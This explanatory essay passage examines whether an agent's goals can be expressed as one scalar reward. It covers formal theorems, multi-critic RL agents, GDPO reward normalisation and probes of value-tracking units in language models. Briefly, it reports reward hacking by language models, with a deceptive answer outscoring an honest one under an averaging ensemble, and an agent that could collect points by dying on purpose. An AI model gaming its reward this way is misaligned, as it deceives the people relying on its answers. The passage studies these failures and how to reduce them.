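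Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept much of this but object to the assumption that the reward is a scalar. They point out that an agent with a vector reward can learn about goals it is not currently pursuing, and so adjust quickly when its priorities change. This speeds up learning, as separate critics for food and water do, but it doesn't show that a scalar can't express the goal. They also argue that pain and hunger can't share one signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a single reward that depends on the state of the body can punish pain heavily right away and hunger only when it becomes severe.

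Vamplew and colleagues' stronger argument is that some ways of trading off goals cannot be expressed as a scalar. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and Vamplew and colleagues reply that an agent might need other kinds.

### A compromise that no weighted sum favours

Suppose an animal can spend each day in one of three places. The valley gives 10 units of food and no water, written (10, 0). The river gives (0, 10), and the oasis gives (4, 4). An animal that needs both food and water might sensibly choose the oasis.

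No weighted sum of food and water makes the oasis the best choice. If food has a weight of w and water a weight of 1 − w, the valley scores 10w, the river scores 10(1 − w) and the oasis always scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so the valley or the river scores at least 5. Yet neither of them beats the oasis on both food and water.

Other scalarisation rules do favour it. The minimum rule scores each place by whichever of the two amounts is smaller, which gives 0 for the valley, 0 for the river and 4 for the oasis. Another rule adds up logarithms:

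score = log(1 + food) + log(1 + water)

The valley and the river each score 2.40, and the oasis scores 3.22. Logarithms favour balance because the first units of each resource add more to the score than later ones. Going from 0 to 4 units of food adds 1.61, while going from 4 to 10 adds only 0.79.

A designer could still get the animal to the oasis with one scalar reward by giving it a reward of 1 for going there and 0 for going anywhere else. More generally, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for any policy (a rule for what to do in each state) that depends only on the present state and involves no chance, some scalar reward makes that policy the best one. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a test, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy. They argue that the reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly,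 including those that choose at random.

By that stricter test, Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar reward can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. The proof assumes that the rule ranks policies by their expected totals, and that the new reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action. The minimum rule fails the test unless one reward is always the smallest. A rule that counts how many goals reach a threshold also fails, as does a rule that maximises one reward while keeping another above a limit. Skalse and Abate compare their result with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that if a group's preferences depend only on how well each member expects to do, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

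Strict priority also fails. An animal following this rule compares food first and looks at water only to break a tie. For the three places, weighting food 1,000 times as heavily as water would give the same ranking. But if one policy brings 0.001 more units of food on average and another brings 10 more units of water, the weighted sum ranks the second policy higher, while the priority rule ranks the first higher. Any larger weight would fail in the same way for a small enough difference in food.

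### Each day or the average

Choosing at random creates options that the three places don't offer. If the animal tosses a coin each morning to choose between the valley and the river, it averages (5, 5), which is more food and more water than the oasis gives. But on any single day it goes without food or without water.

| Rule | Valley | River | Oasis | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights of one half | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
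| Minimum, applied to each day | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimum, applied to the average | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Logarithms, applied to each day | 2.40 | 2.40 | 3.22 | 2.40 |
| Logarithms, applied to the average | 2.40 | 2.40 | 3.22 | 3.58 |

The oasis is best if each day has to be good, and the coin toss is best if only the average counts. The two ways of applying a rule can give different answers unless the rule is a weighted sum. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a company that processes thousands of videos a day and a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company can judge its method by average speed and power consumption, but the patient will never experience the average outcome.

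A designer can also apply the rule at every moment and add up the scores. If the animal picks up one unit at a time, the minimum at each moment is 0 wherever it goes. With logarithms, each unit adds 0.69, so the ten units of food in the valley score 6.9 and the eight mixed units at the oasis score 5.5. Scoring each moment separately suits harms that don't accumulate across events. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car, where many light bumps never add up to one serious crash.

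One problem can involve several timescales at once. In the main example from Mertens and colleagues, three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxin, and a worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill. Harm rises steeply at around 25 in a day or 400 in a month. On the most toxic task (toxicity 70), the most skilled worker (skill 0.75) gets a dose of about 17.5 a day, which is below the daily danger level but would add up to 525 in 30 days. Sharing the task would give the next most skilled worker 28 in a day, which is above the daily level. Mertens and colleagues report that judging the schedule by the day, by the month or by the long-run average leads to different schedules, and that considering all three together leads to yet another.

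### Five conditions for a single reward

The expected reward of the coin toss lies halfway between the expected rewards of its two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. But an animal that applies the minimum rule to the average ranks the toss above both the valley and the river. No scalar reward can express that preference, even one that depends on everything the animal has done.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a scalar reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done, and between gambles whose outcomes are histories. The preferences must satisfy five conditions:

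- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. It is never without a view.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into both options does not change the preference. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
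- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes strict priority, under which no chance of gaining water is worth any loss of food.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that experience. An earlier event can make later ones matter less, but it can't reverse their order.

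The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that each history can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues proved that all five conditions hold if and only if a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary with experience, gives the same ranking as the agent's preferences.

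The four older conditions already guarantee a scalar reward if the reward may depend on the past. At each step, the agent receives the change in the utility of its history. Suppose the utility of a day is the smaller of its food and water totals. At the oasis, the animal might first eat four units of food, which earns nothing, and then drink four units of water, each of which raises the smaller total by 1. It earns 4 for the day, compared with 0 in the valley or at the river. An ordinary learner that can sense its running totals can therefore learn to choose the oasis.

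Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward works in the same way, because the body's levels record what the animal has eaten and drunk. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that having several drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula can merge them and the state can include any weights that vary with context. (It also cites the feature-specific errors of Lee and colleagues and the modular agents of Dulberg and colleagues as evidence against scalar reward. But Lee and colleagues derived those errors from a scalar reward, and the modular agents showed an advantage in learning, not a goal that a scalar can't express.)

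Without the running totals, the usual learning algorithms fail. Temporal-difference learning requires the value of a day to equal the value of the part so far plus the value of the rest. Under the minimum rule, a morning of (4, 0) and an afternoon of (0, 4) are each worth 0, but the whole day, (4, 4), is worth 4. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) cites this failure of addition as the reason many methods can't handle such rules.

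Adding the totals to the state makes learning harder. Recording food and water each from 0 to 10 multiplies the number of states by 121, and the agent has to learn a value for every state. A goal can therefore have a scalar reward that no agent of realistic size could learn from. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that much of the interest in rewards has been in what they make easy to compute, and less in which goals they can express.

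### Goals with a limit

No amount of memory helps with a goal that violates independence. Suppose the animal wants as much food as possible but needs an average of at least 4 units of water a day. It prefers the oasis to the valley, because the valley has no water. If it has to spend half its days at the river in either case, the oasis and river together give a daily average of 2 units of food and 7 of water, while the valley and river give 5 of each. Both combinations provide enough water, and the second gives more food, so the animal now prefers the valley. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits can violate both independence and continuity.

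The best policy for this animal is to go to the valley on a random 60% of days and to the river on the rest, for an average of (6, 4). A scalar reward can't make this policy better than all others. If food and water have equal weights, every mixture of valley and river scores the same, and with any other weights it is best to go to the same place every day.

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can question whether anyone has such a goal. Thirst affects an animal on particular days, and a reward with memory can express a limit for each day. Over many days, the animal can also average (6, 4) without relying on chance, by going to the valley on three days in every five and to the river on the other two. A reward that depends on running totals over the five days can express a preference for that schedule. The objection is strongest for decisions that happen once, such as when a parent has one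 ticket for two children and would rather toss a coin than choose one child. Even there, a defender can include the toss in the history, so that winning a fair toss and receiving the ticket as a favourite are different outcomes.

### Two states and the same action

The fifth condition is easier to violate. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, even in tiny environments. One of their examples is making a robot on a grid always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

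Two states are enough to see why. Suppose a driver goes back and forth between Mill Street and Park Street and can keep left or right on each. The designer doesn't mind which side the driver uses, as long as it is the same on both streets. The driver visits each street equally often whatever side it chooses, so its total is a reward for Mill Street plus a reward for Park Street. (Discounting would multiply each street's reward by a constant, which does not change the argument.) Write M_L for the reward for keeping left on Mill Street, and so on. The two acceptable policies have totals of M_L + P_L and M_R + P_R, and the two unacceptable ones have M_L + P_R and M_R + P_L. Each pair adds up to the same sum:

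(M_L + P_L) + (M_R + P_R) = (M_L + P_R) + (M_R + P_L)

Suppose a policy's score is the sum of its rewards on Mill Street and Park Street, and the acceptable policies are keeping left on both streets or keeping right on both. The two acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, because each pair's scores add up to the same total. For example, if the rewards are 3 for left and 1 for right on Mill Street, and 2 for left and 5 for right on Park Street, the acceptable policies score 5 and 6, but keeping left on Mill Street and right on Park Street scores 8.

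Abel and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the reverse task, which requires a different action in each state. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth condition. The designer prefers left on Park Street if the driver kept left on Mill Street, and right if the driver kept right, so an earlier event reverses the designer's preference between later ones. Adding memory again solves the problem. If the state records which side the driver last used, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the driver uses that side again.

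To estimate how often a Markov reward can express a task, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every case, a Markov reward could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but the designer must know the environment exactly. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward working in both.

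Skalse and Abate found a similar dependence on the environment in tasks about what an agent could do, such as instructing a robot to always be able to return to its starting point. In a known building, a designer can list the rooms with no way back and punish the robot for entering them. No ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every possible building, because the reward depends on what happens, not on what could happen.

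Attitudes to risk raise the problem of memory again. Many people would prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe this preference by applying a curve, such as the square root, to the total reward. The certain reward is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate asked whether a designer could build the curve into a new Markov reward. They proved that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new reward must rank every sequence of states and actions as the old one did, the new total can differ only by a constant multiplier and an added constant. That change doesn't affect the choice between gambles.

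Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent risk aversion. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which covers only Markov rewards, because in Silver and colleagues' framework the environment can use the whole history to produce the reward. Such a reward could equal the increase in the square root of the running total.

### Whether choosing forces a single ordering

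An agent with several goals still has to do one thing at a time, which may suggest that its goals can be written as one reward. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) starts from the premise that anyone who selects one policy has reduced its several values to one number, if only implicitly.

Even if that is right, it gives one number for each policy, which is weaker than one reward for each moment. The minimum rule applied to the average gives every policy a single number, but no scalar reward is equivalent to it. Roijers and colleagues treat scoring policies and finding an equivalent scalar reward as separate steps, and note that the second can fail. A single choice also reveals very little, because an observer who sees the animal go to the oasis can say that it maximised a reward of 1 for going there, and could have explained any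 other choice in the same way.

A better argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences harms itself. An animal that prefers the valley to the river, the river to the oasis and the oasis to the valley would give up a little food for each swap and end up where it started with less, again and again. This is a good argument for transitivity, and a similar one supports independence. An animal that prefers a coin toss between two destinations to either destination will want to toss again as soon as the coin lands, so it will never set off unless it lets the first toss decide.

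Completeness is the hardest of the conditions to defend. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between finding two things equally good and having no preference between them, and mention axioms without completeness that Robert Aumann published in 1962. If the animal found the valley and the river exactly equal, it would choose the river once the river offered one more unit of water, (0, 11). If it had no preference between them, it may still have none after that improvement.

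One way to model such an animal is to give it a range of weights. Suppose food's weight can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the animal prefers one place to another only if the first scores higher at every weight in the range. As the weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the valley's score rises from 3 to 7, the river's falls from 7 to 3, and the oasis's stays at 4. No place beats another at every weight, so the animal may go to any of them, including the oasis, which isn't the best at any single weight. If the animal can toss a coin to choose between the valley and the river, the toss has an expected score of 5 at every weight, so the animal prefers it to the oasis.

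Critics reply that gaps in preference can also cause losses. The animal could swap the improved river (0, 11) for the valley, since it has no preference between them, and then swap the valley for the ordinary river (0, 10). It would end up with one less unit of water and nothing in return. But it can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

With that rule, the animal's choices look consistent in hindsight, and an observer could write down a scalar reward that fits them. However, the reward would depend on the order of the offers. An animal that has given up the improved river must refuse the ordinary one, while an animal that started in the valley can accept it. An agent therefore has to remember its past choices to avoid sure losses, but it does not need a complete ordering of its options before it makes them.

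## Artificial agents trained with several rewards or critics

Engineers often keep rewards separate even when a weighted sum would fully express the goal, usually because a critic can learn the parts more easily than the total. Almost every design still combines the parts into one number before the agent acts, and much of the engineering concerns when and how to combine them.

### From many predictors to one score

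In 2011, Sutton and colleagues introduced Horde, a system of many small learners called demons, which all learn from the same stream of experience. The designer gives each demon a policy and a pseudo-reward, which can be any signal worth predicting. The demon learns to predict how much of that signal the agent would collect by following that policy. On a robot, the pseudo-reward might be 1 whenever the bumper touches something, and the policy might be to drive straight ahead, so the demon's prediction works as a collision warning.

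In off-policy learning, a learner improves its prediction about one way of behaving while the agent behaves in another. The demon for driving straight can learn from the moments when the robot happens to drive straight and ignore the rest, so many demons can learn at once. Their pseudo-rewards are not goals and do not have to be added together.

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues at Microsoft Maluuba, 2017) used similar predictors to pursue a single score. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the player collects pellets and fruit in a maze and avoids ghosts. The agent had a separate reward and a separate predictor, or head, for every pellet, fruit and ghost. At each step, every head estimates the value of each possible move for its own object. The agent adds up the estimates and makes the move with the highest total.

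Each head has an easy problem, because the value of one pellet depends on little more than where Ms. Pac-Man is. The researchers estimated that the game has about 10⁷⁷ possible screens, but each of their roughly 1,800 predictors had to handle only about 1,000 situations. In a simpler fruit-collecting task, a network that learned from a separate error for each fruit did clearly better than a copy that learned from the error in the total.

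In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent averaged 23,770 points from random starting positions, compared with 15,375 for a human player and 2,251 for the best earlier program. These scores do not show how much splitting the reward helped, because the researchers also gave the agent the positions of the objects and set many of the heads' weights by hand. A standard agent that received the object positions scored 2,423 from the fixed start, compared with 2,168 from raw pixels, so the positions alone were not enough to produce the high score.

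Adding up the heads' estimates caused two problems. A ghost initially had a weight of −1,000 and a pellet a weight of 10, so when few pellets remained, the ghost heads outweighed everything else. The agent avoided ghosts and failed to finish levels. Its score also rose to about 10,000 and then fell as it learned more about ghosts. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the combined estimate from the point-scoring heads to lie between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost weight to −10.

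The other problem, which Mahajan and Seymour later described for two juices, is that each learner assumes it will control every later choice. Van Seijen and colleagues reduced this problem by having each head predict the reward that would follow if the agent moved at random. When all the heads assume the same behaviour, their predictions add up to exactly the value of the total reward under that behaviour. Assuming random movement is good enough to show which way the pellets are, and in the fruit task it worked better than letting each head assume its own best policy.

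### Separate values for score and curiosity

A split critic is especially useful when two rewards need different timescales. Rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge can be hundreds of steps apart, so an agent that learns only from the score rarely gets far. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) added a reward for novelty. One neural network, which never changes, turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to reproduce the list, and its error is the novelty reward. The error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees more screens like them.

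Burda and colleagues argue that an agent should count curiosity rewards from later games, because the next game may have new things to find. If it also counted points from later games, it could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The two rewards worked best with different discount factors, 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for curiosity. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its value at 0.999 and only 0.004% at 0.99.

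An ordinary critic treats all rewards alike, with one discount factor and one rule for handling the end of a game. The agent's network therefore had two value outputs, each of which learned from its own reward, and their sum was used to train a single actor. This agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent without the curiosity reward and 4,753 for an average human. When both rewards stopped at the end of a game and had the same discount factor, a single value output did slightly better than two, so the benefit came from treating the rewards differently.

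The second reward, for curiosity, also often led the agent to jump back and forth over a moving skull once it had collected the points it could reliably get. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and survive. In another part of the game, the agent has to save two keys for the final doors, but the curiosity reward was too weak there, and the sum of the two rewards favoured using the keys on earlier doors that give points immediately.

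These Atari scores are now out of date. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which also kept separate value estimates for game score and curiosity rewards, beat the standard human score on all 57 games.

### Successor features

The agents above combine their predictions using weights that the designer sets in advance. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, let the weights change after learning. As in the dopamine theory of Gardner and colleagues, the agent calculates values by multiplying feature predictions by current rewards, but it makes a separate set of predictions for each action under a given policy.

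An agent can store these predictions for several policies and reuse them for a new task. Suppose it has learned one policy for fetching food and another for fetching water. For each policy, the table gives the predicted amounts of food and water if the agent takes one step and then follows that policy.

| Stored policy | Go left first | Go right first |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch food | 5 food, 1 water | 2 food, 2 water |
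| Fetch water | 0 food, 3 water | 1 food, 6 water |

If food and water are now worth 1 each, the four totals are 6, 4, 3 and 7. The agent goes right, which has the highest total, and repeats the calculation at the next state. With accurate predictions, this method does at least as well on the new task as any one of the stored policies. It can still miss the best solution if none of the stored policies comes close to it.

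### Several critics in one robot

Separate critics have become common in robot training. A walking robot may get a reward at every step for matching a commanded speed, and another only when a foot lands in the right place. A single critic that predicts the sum has to fit both patterns at once. *APEX* (2025), which trains legged robots to imitate recorded movements, uses one critic for imitation and another for the task, partly so that the result depends less on exactly how the rewards are weighted. *PUMA* (2026), a system for four-legged parkour, has separate critics for following commands, placing the feet and avoiding undesirable movements. *GUIDE* (2026), a navigation system, separates frequent rewards from rare ones.

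*Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot that has to walk while moving its arm accurately. Walking favours a level body, but tilting the body extends the arm's reach. The researchers trained one critic for walking, one for the arm and one for the timing of the feet. Each critic produces an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than that critic predicted. The method rescales the three advantages to a common spread and uses their sum to train one actor for all 18 motors.

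In simulation, the robot's arm was off target by 1.8 centimetres on average when the robot stood, compared with 3.9 to 5.8 for four other controllers. When the robot walked, the error was 3.6 centimetres, compared with 4.4 for the best alternative. The controllers differed in many ways besides their critics, such as how they specified the arm's movement, so these figures do not measure how much the separate critics contributed.

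*TactileStep* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training a simulated humanoid robot with either one critic or two, using the same rewards and training budget. The version with two critics landed more softly on all six kinds of terrain, and the gain was largest where landing well is hardest. The average landing force fell from 307 to 278 newtons on flat ground and from 580 to 321 newtons going down stairs.

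Other comparisons are less conclusive. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained a humanoid to walk and reach. The version with two critics initially reached targets 3.5 times as fast as the version with one. But the test had locked the fingers open, and the version with one critic had learned to control its fingers. When that version could move its fingers, the version with two critics was 1.3 times as fast. Each version came from a single training run, and the two runs also differed in their rewards, exercises and update rule. Yardımcı concludes that the result can't separate the effect of the second critic from the effects of these other differences.

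The agents differ in which of the four places holds several numbers and in where those numbers merge:

| Design | Rewards | Value predictions and errors | Action chooser | Where the numbers merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horde | One pseudo-reward per demon | One per demon | Separate from the demons | Nowhere, unless a designer adds a rule |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | One per object | One per head | One | At each choice, as a sum of action values |
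| Random network distillation | Score and curiosity | Two | One | In training, before the error reaches the actor |
| Successor features | One weight per feature | One per feature for each stored policy | One | At each choice, as a weighted sum |
| Robots with several critics | Two or three groups | One per group | Usually one, but Yardımcı's robot had one for the legs and one for the arm | In training, as a sum of rescaled advantages |

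Yardımcı's version with two critics comes closest to putting two complete learners in one body, each with its own reward, critic and actor. But the two actors control different joints, so the agent never has to resolve a conflict between them over the same movement.

### Reward models for language models

The reward for a language model usually has to come from another program. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to score new ones. A single score has to cover helpfulness, honesty, safety and style, and the language model may find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

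Safe RLHF, which a team at Peking University published in 2023, separates two of these goals. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) People judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the team trains a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second. The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit, using the signal

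training signal = reward − λ × cost

The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose a detailed but risky answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a cautious answer has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0.2, the risky answer scores 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.6 and the cautious one 0.7. With λ = 1, the scores are 1 and 1.5, so training favours the cautious answer. The reward and cost are still combined into one number at any moment, but the weight changes with the model's behaviour. This suits a goal that includes a limit, which a fixed weighted sum may not express.

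In an ensemble of reward models, by contrast, all the members estimate the same reward, in the hope that a trick that fools one will not fool the others. Suppose three models score an honest answer 6, 7 and 6, and a deceptive one 9, 9 and 3. The average favours the deceptive answer by 7 to 6.3, but the minimum favours the honest one by 6 to 3. If the deceptive answer had scored 9, 9 and 8, it would have won by either rule. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not remove it, because their members shared some of the same errors. Members that differed from the start of their training were more useful than members that differed only in the last stage.

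### When one reward drowns another

Many laboratories now train language models with rules that check the answer directly, such as whether a sum is correct or a program runs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for this. It has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward:

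advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. The usual practice with several rewards is to add them up and apply this formula to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, instead applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds up the results. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards does not make the training steps larger.

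The difference is greatest when the rewards have very different spreads. For example, four answers might get 1 or 0 for correctness and between 10 and 40 points for style.

| Answer | Correct | Style | Advantage from style alone | Advantage, summing first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | −1.16 | −1.15 | −0.30 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 1.25 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −0.39 | −0.43 | −1.25 |
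| D | 0 | 40 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 0.30 |

Summing the rewards before normalising gives almost the same advantages as ignoring correctness, so the model learns most strongly to write more answers like D, which is incorrect. Normalising each reward before summing lets both affect the advantages, and B, which is correct and fairly stylish, gets the highest. D still has a positive advantage because the two rewards have equal weight. Doubling the weight on correctness after normalising gives A an advantage of 0.57 and D one of −0.57. If the rewards were summed first, D would keep the highest advantage even with the weight on correctness doubled.

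Dividing the style points by a suitable constant would also fix this example, but a single constant cannot adjust for how the spread of each reward varies from question to question and changes as the model improves.

Normalising makes the effective weight on each reward depend on how the other answers in the group scored, so the model no longer maximises one fixed weighted sum. If 15 of 16 answers follow a required format, the one that fails gets an advantage of −3.75 for that reward, compared with −0.97 if half the answers had failed.

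Liu and colleagues focus on a related fault, in which different results become indistinguishable. With two answers and two rewards of 0 or 1, the formula gives the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Normalising each reward before adding them correctly gives larger advantages, −1.41 and 1.41, in the second case, where the better answer met both goals. Contrary to their claim, their method does not separate three answers that meet different goals but have equal totals, with rewards of (1, 1, 0) for one goal and (0, 0, 1) for the other. By their own equations, the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every answer gets 0.

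### What normalising first gained

Liu and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In one task, the models had to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Over five runs, the smallest model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, up from 17.9% before training. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which partly solves the problem of indistinguishable results, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

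In the maths task, the models got one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping it under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and the same in one, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently does better holds for length but not quite for accuracy.

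Training for brevity also reduced accuracy on problems from AIME, a hard American maths competition. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.4% before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO. Both methods learned the easy length reward within about 100 steps, and accuracy fell at first. Halving the weight on length made little difference. Accuracy improved when the length and correctness rewards were multiplied instead of added, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With this change, GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME and GRPO 53.3%.

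When a third reward was added for code that runs without errors, models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests on programming problems, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

Other groups adopted GDPO within months. *APE* (2026), which rewrites people's prompts for image generators, uses GRPO when it has one reward and GDPO when another model scores several features of the image. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that searches for information, and weights each normalised reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, covers GDPO and another method for combining rewards.

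Like the robots with several critics, GDPO keeps the rewards and their errors separate and merges them just before the model learns from them. The result is a single language model, which may or may not keep an internal record of which reward caused which change.

### Units that follow value in a language model

Some language models seem to represent how well they are doing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to read one layer of a model and predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe learned from the temporal-difference error, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its inputs were the layer's units, which are among the thousands of numbers in the model's internal state. When they removed the inputs that mattered least, the probe predicted about as well from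 fewer than 1% of the units, which they call value neurons.

Before the model began answering, the probe could tell questions the model would get right from questions it would get wrong, though not very reliably. Given one of each, the probe ranked them correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Question length alone achieved 62% and did better than the probe on the smallest model, so part of the signal may be a simple estimate of difficulty. At the end of the answer, the probe was usually right more than 80% of the time.

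Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of these units to zero, one layer at a time, in a model that solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems. Its score fell to an average of 20.3% across four layers, but was 74.6% when they chose the units at random. In one layer, zeroing the top units also impaired the model on other reasoning tasks but hardly affected its answers to factual questions. They caution that some of the selected units may be ones with unusually large activity, and that a probe trained on different answers might select others. They say an independent replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

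To find units that follow prediction errors, the researchers stopped the model after each paragraph and had it finish the answer several times. They used the share of correct answers as the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next as the error. If three of ten attempts were correct before a paragraph and eight of ten after it, the error would be about 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict this error and called the units that the probe relied on most "dopamine neurons". The activity of one such unit rose when the model found a key step and fell when it made a mistake.

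The average correlation between the predicted and actual errors across all layers of one model was only 0.28, even though the researchers had excluded every error smaller than 0.3. The predictions were still useful. When three models wrote four versions of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted error, they solved an average of 72.3% of maths problems, compared with 66.1% when they kept one at random.

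The signal resembles dopamine in representing a change in expected success, but there is no evidence that it has the same effects. Dopamine bursts change connections in the striatum, whereas a language model's connections do not change while it answers a question. Xu and colleagues also did not show that these units contribute to the model's learning during training. Value-related units overlapped heavily between a model and two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning, so that training probably did not create them. The researchers describe the names as analogies of computational role, not evidence of a biological match.

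The experiment also used only one reward, correctness, so it can't show whether a language model would predict several rewards separately. Training a model with GDPO on correctness and length would test this directly. If the model predicts the two rewards separately, setting the units that predict correctness to zero should leave its prediction of length intact.

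## Whether a brain-like AGI would have one objective or several drives

Engineers usually choose an agent's rewards for one task at a time, but an animal has to eat, avoid danger, learn and get on with others throughout its life. A brain-like AGI would be a general AI that learns with the same kinds of algorithms as the brain and has a built-in reward system in place of an animal's innate drives. Nobody has built one, so the debate about whether it would have one objective or several rests mostly on arguments about how brains work, plus a few experiments with small simulated agents.

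### A learner and a built-in teacher

The most developed account of a brain-like AGI comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research. In *Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. A part that learns from scratch becomes useful only through experience, like a neural network whose connections start at random. He thinks this describes more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Genes largely fix its circuits, which control reactions such as vomiting and goosebumps and send reward signals to the Learning Subsystem.

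Byrnes uses the word drive for the source of one component of the reward. Two animals with similar learning algorithms can grow up with very different aims if their drives differ. In his simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a person's brainstem rewards high social status. Explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, form during life when learned ideas become linked to drives.

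That link has to be learned, because genes can't build the idea of debt into a circuit before birth. Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for a sweet taste, tears or goosebumps. One of them predicts valence, his term for how good or bad a thought is overall. Adam Marblestone, in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The Steering Subsystem has no representation of scientists or admiration, but predictors that have learned over a lifetime can translate the situation into signals it responds to.

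When a person thinks of eating sweets, the predictors estimate that a sweet taste is coming. The Steering Subsystem combines all the predictions with what it detects directly, such as pain and hunger, and returns a single valence. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can start to control the body. If it is low, the cortex replaces the thought with another. The signals that follow correct the predictors. Byrnes illustrates the comparison with an imaginary fish swimming home to its cave. At a fork in the route, the thought of going to the reef briefly replaces the thought of the cave, and the new thought stays only if it seems better.

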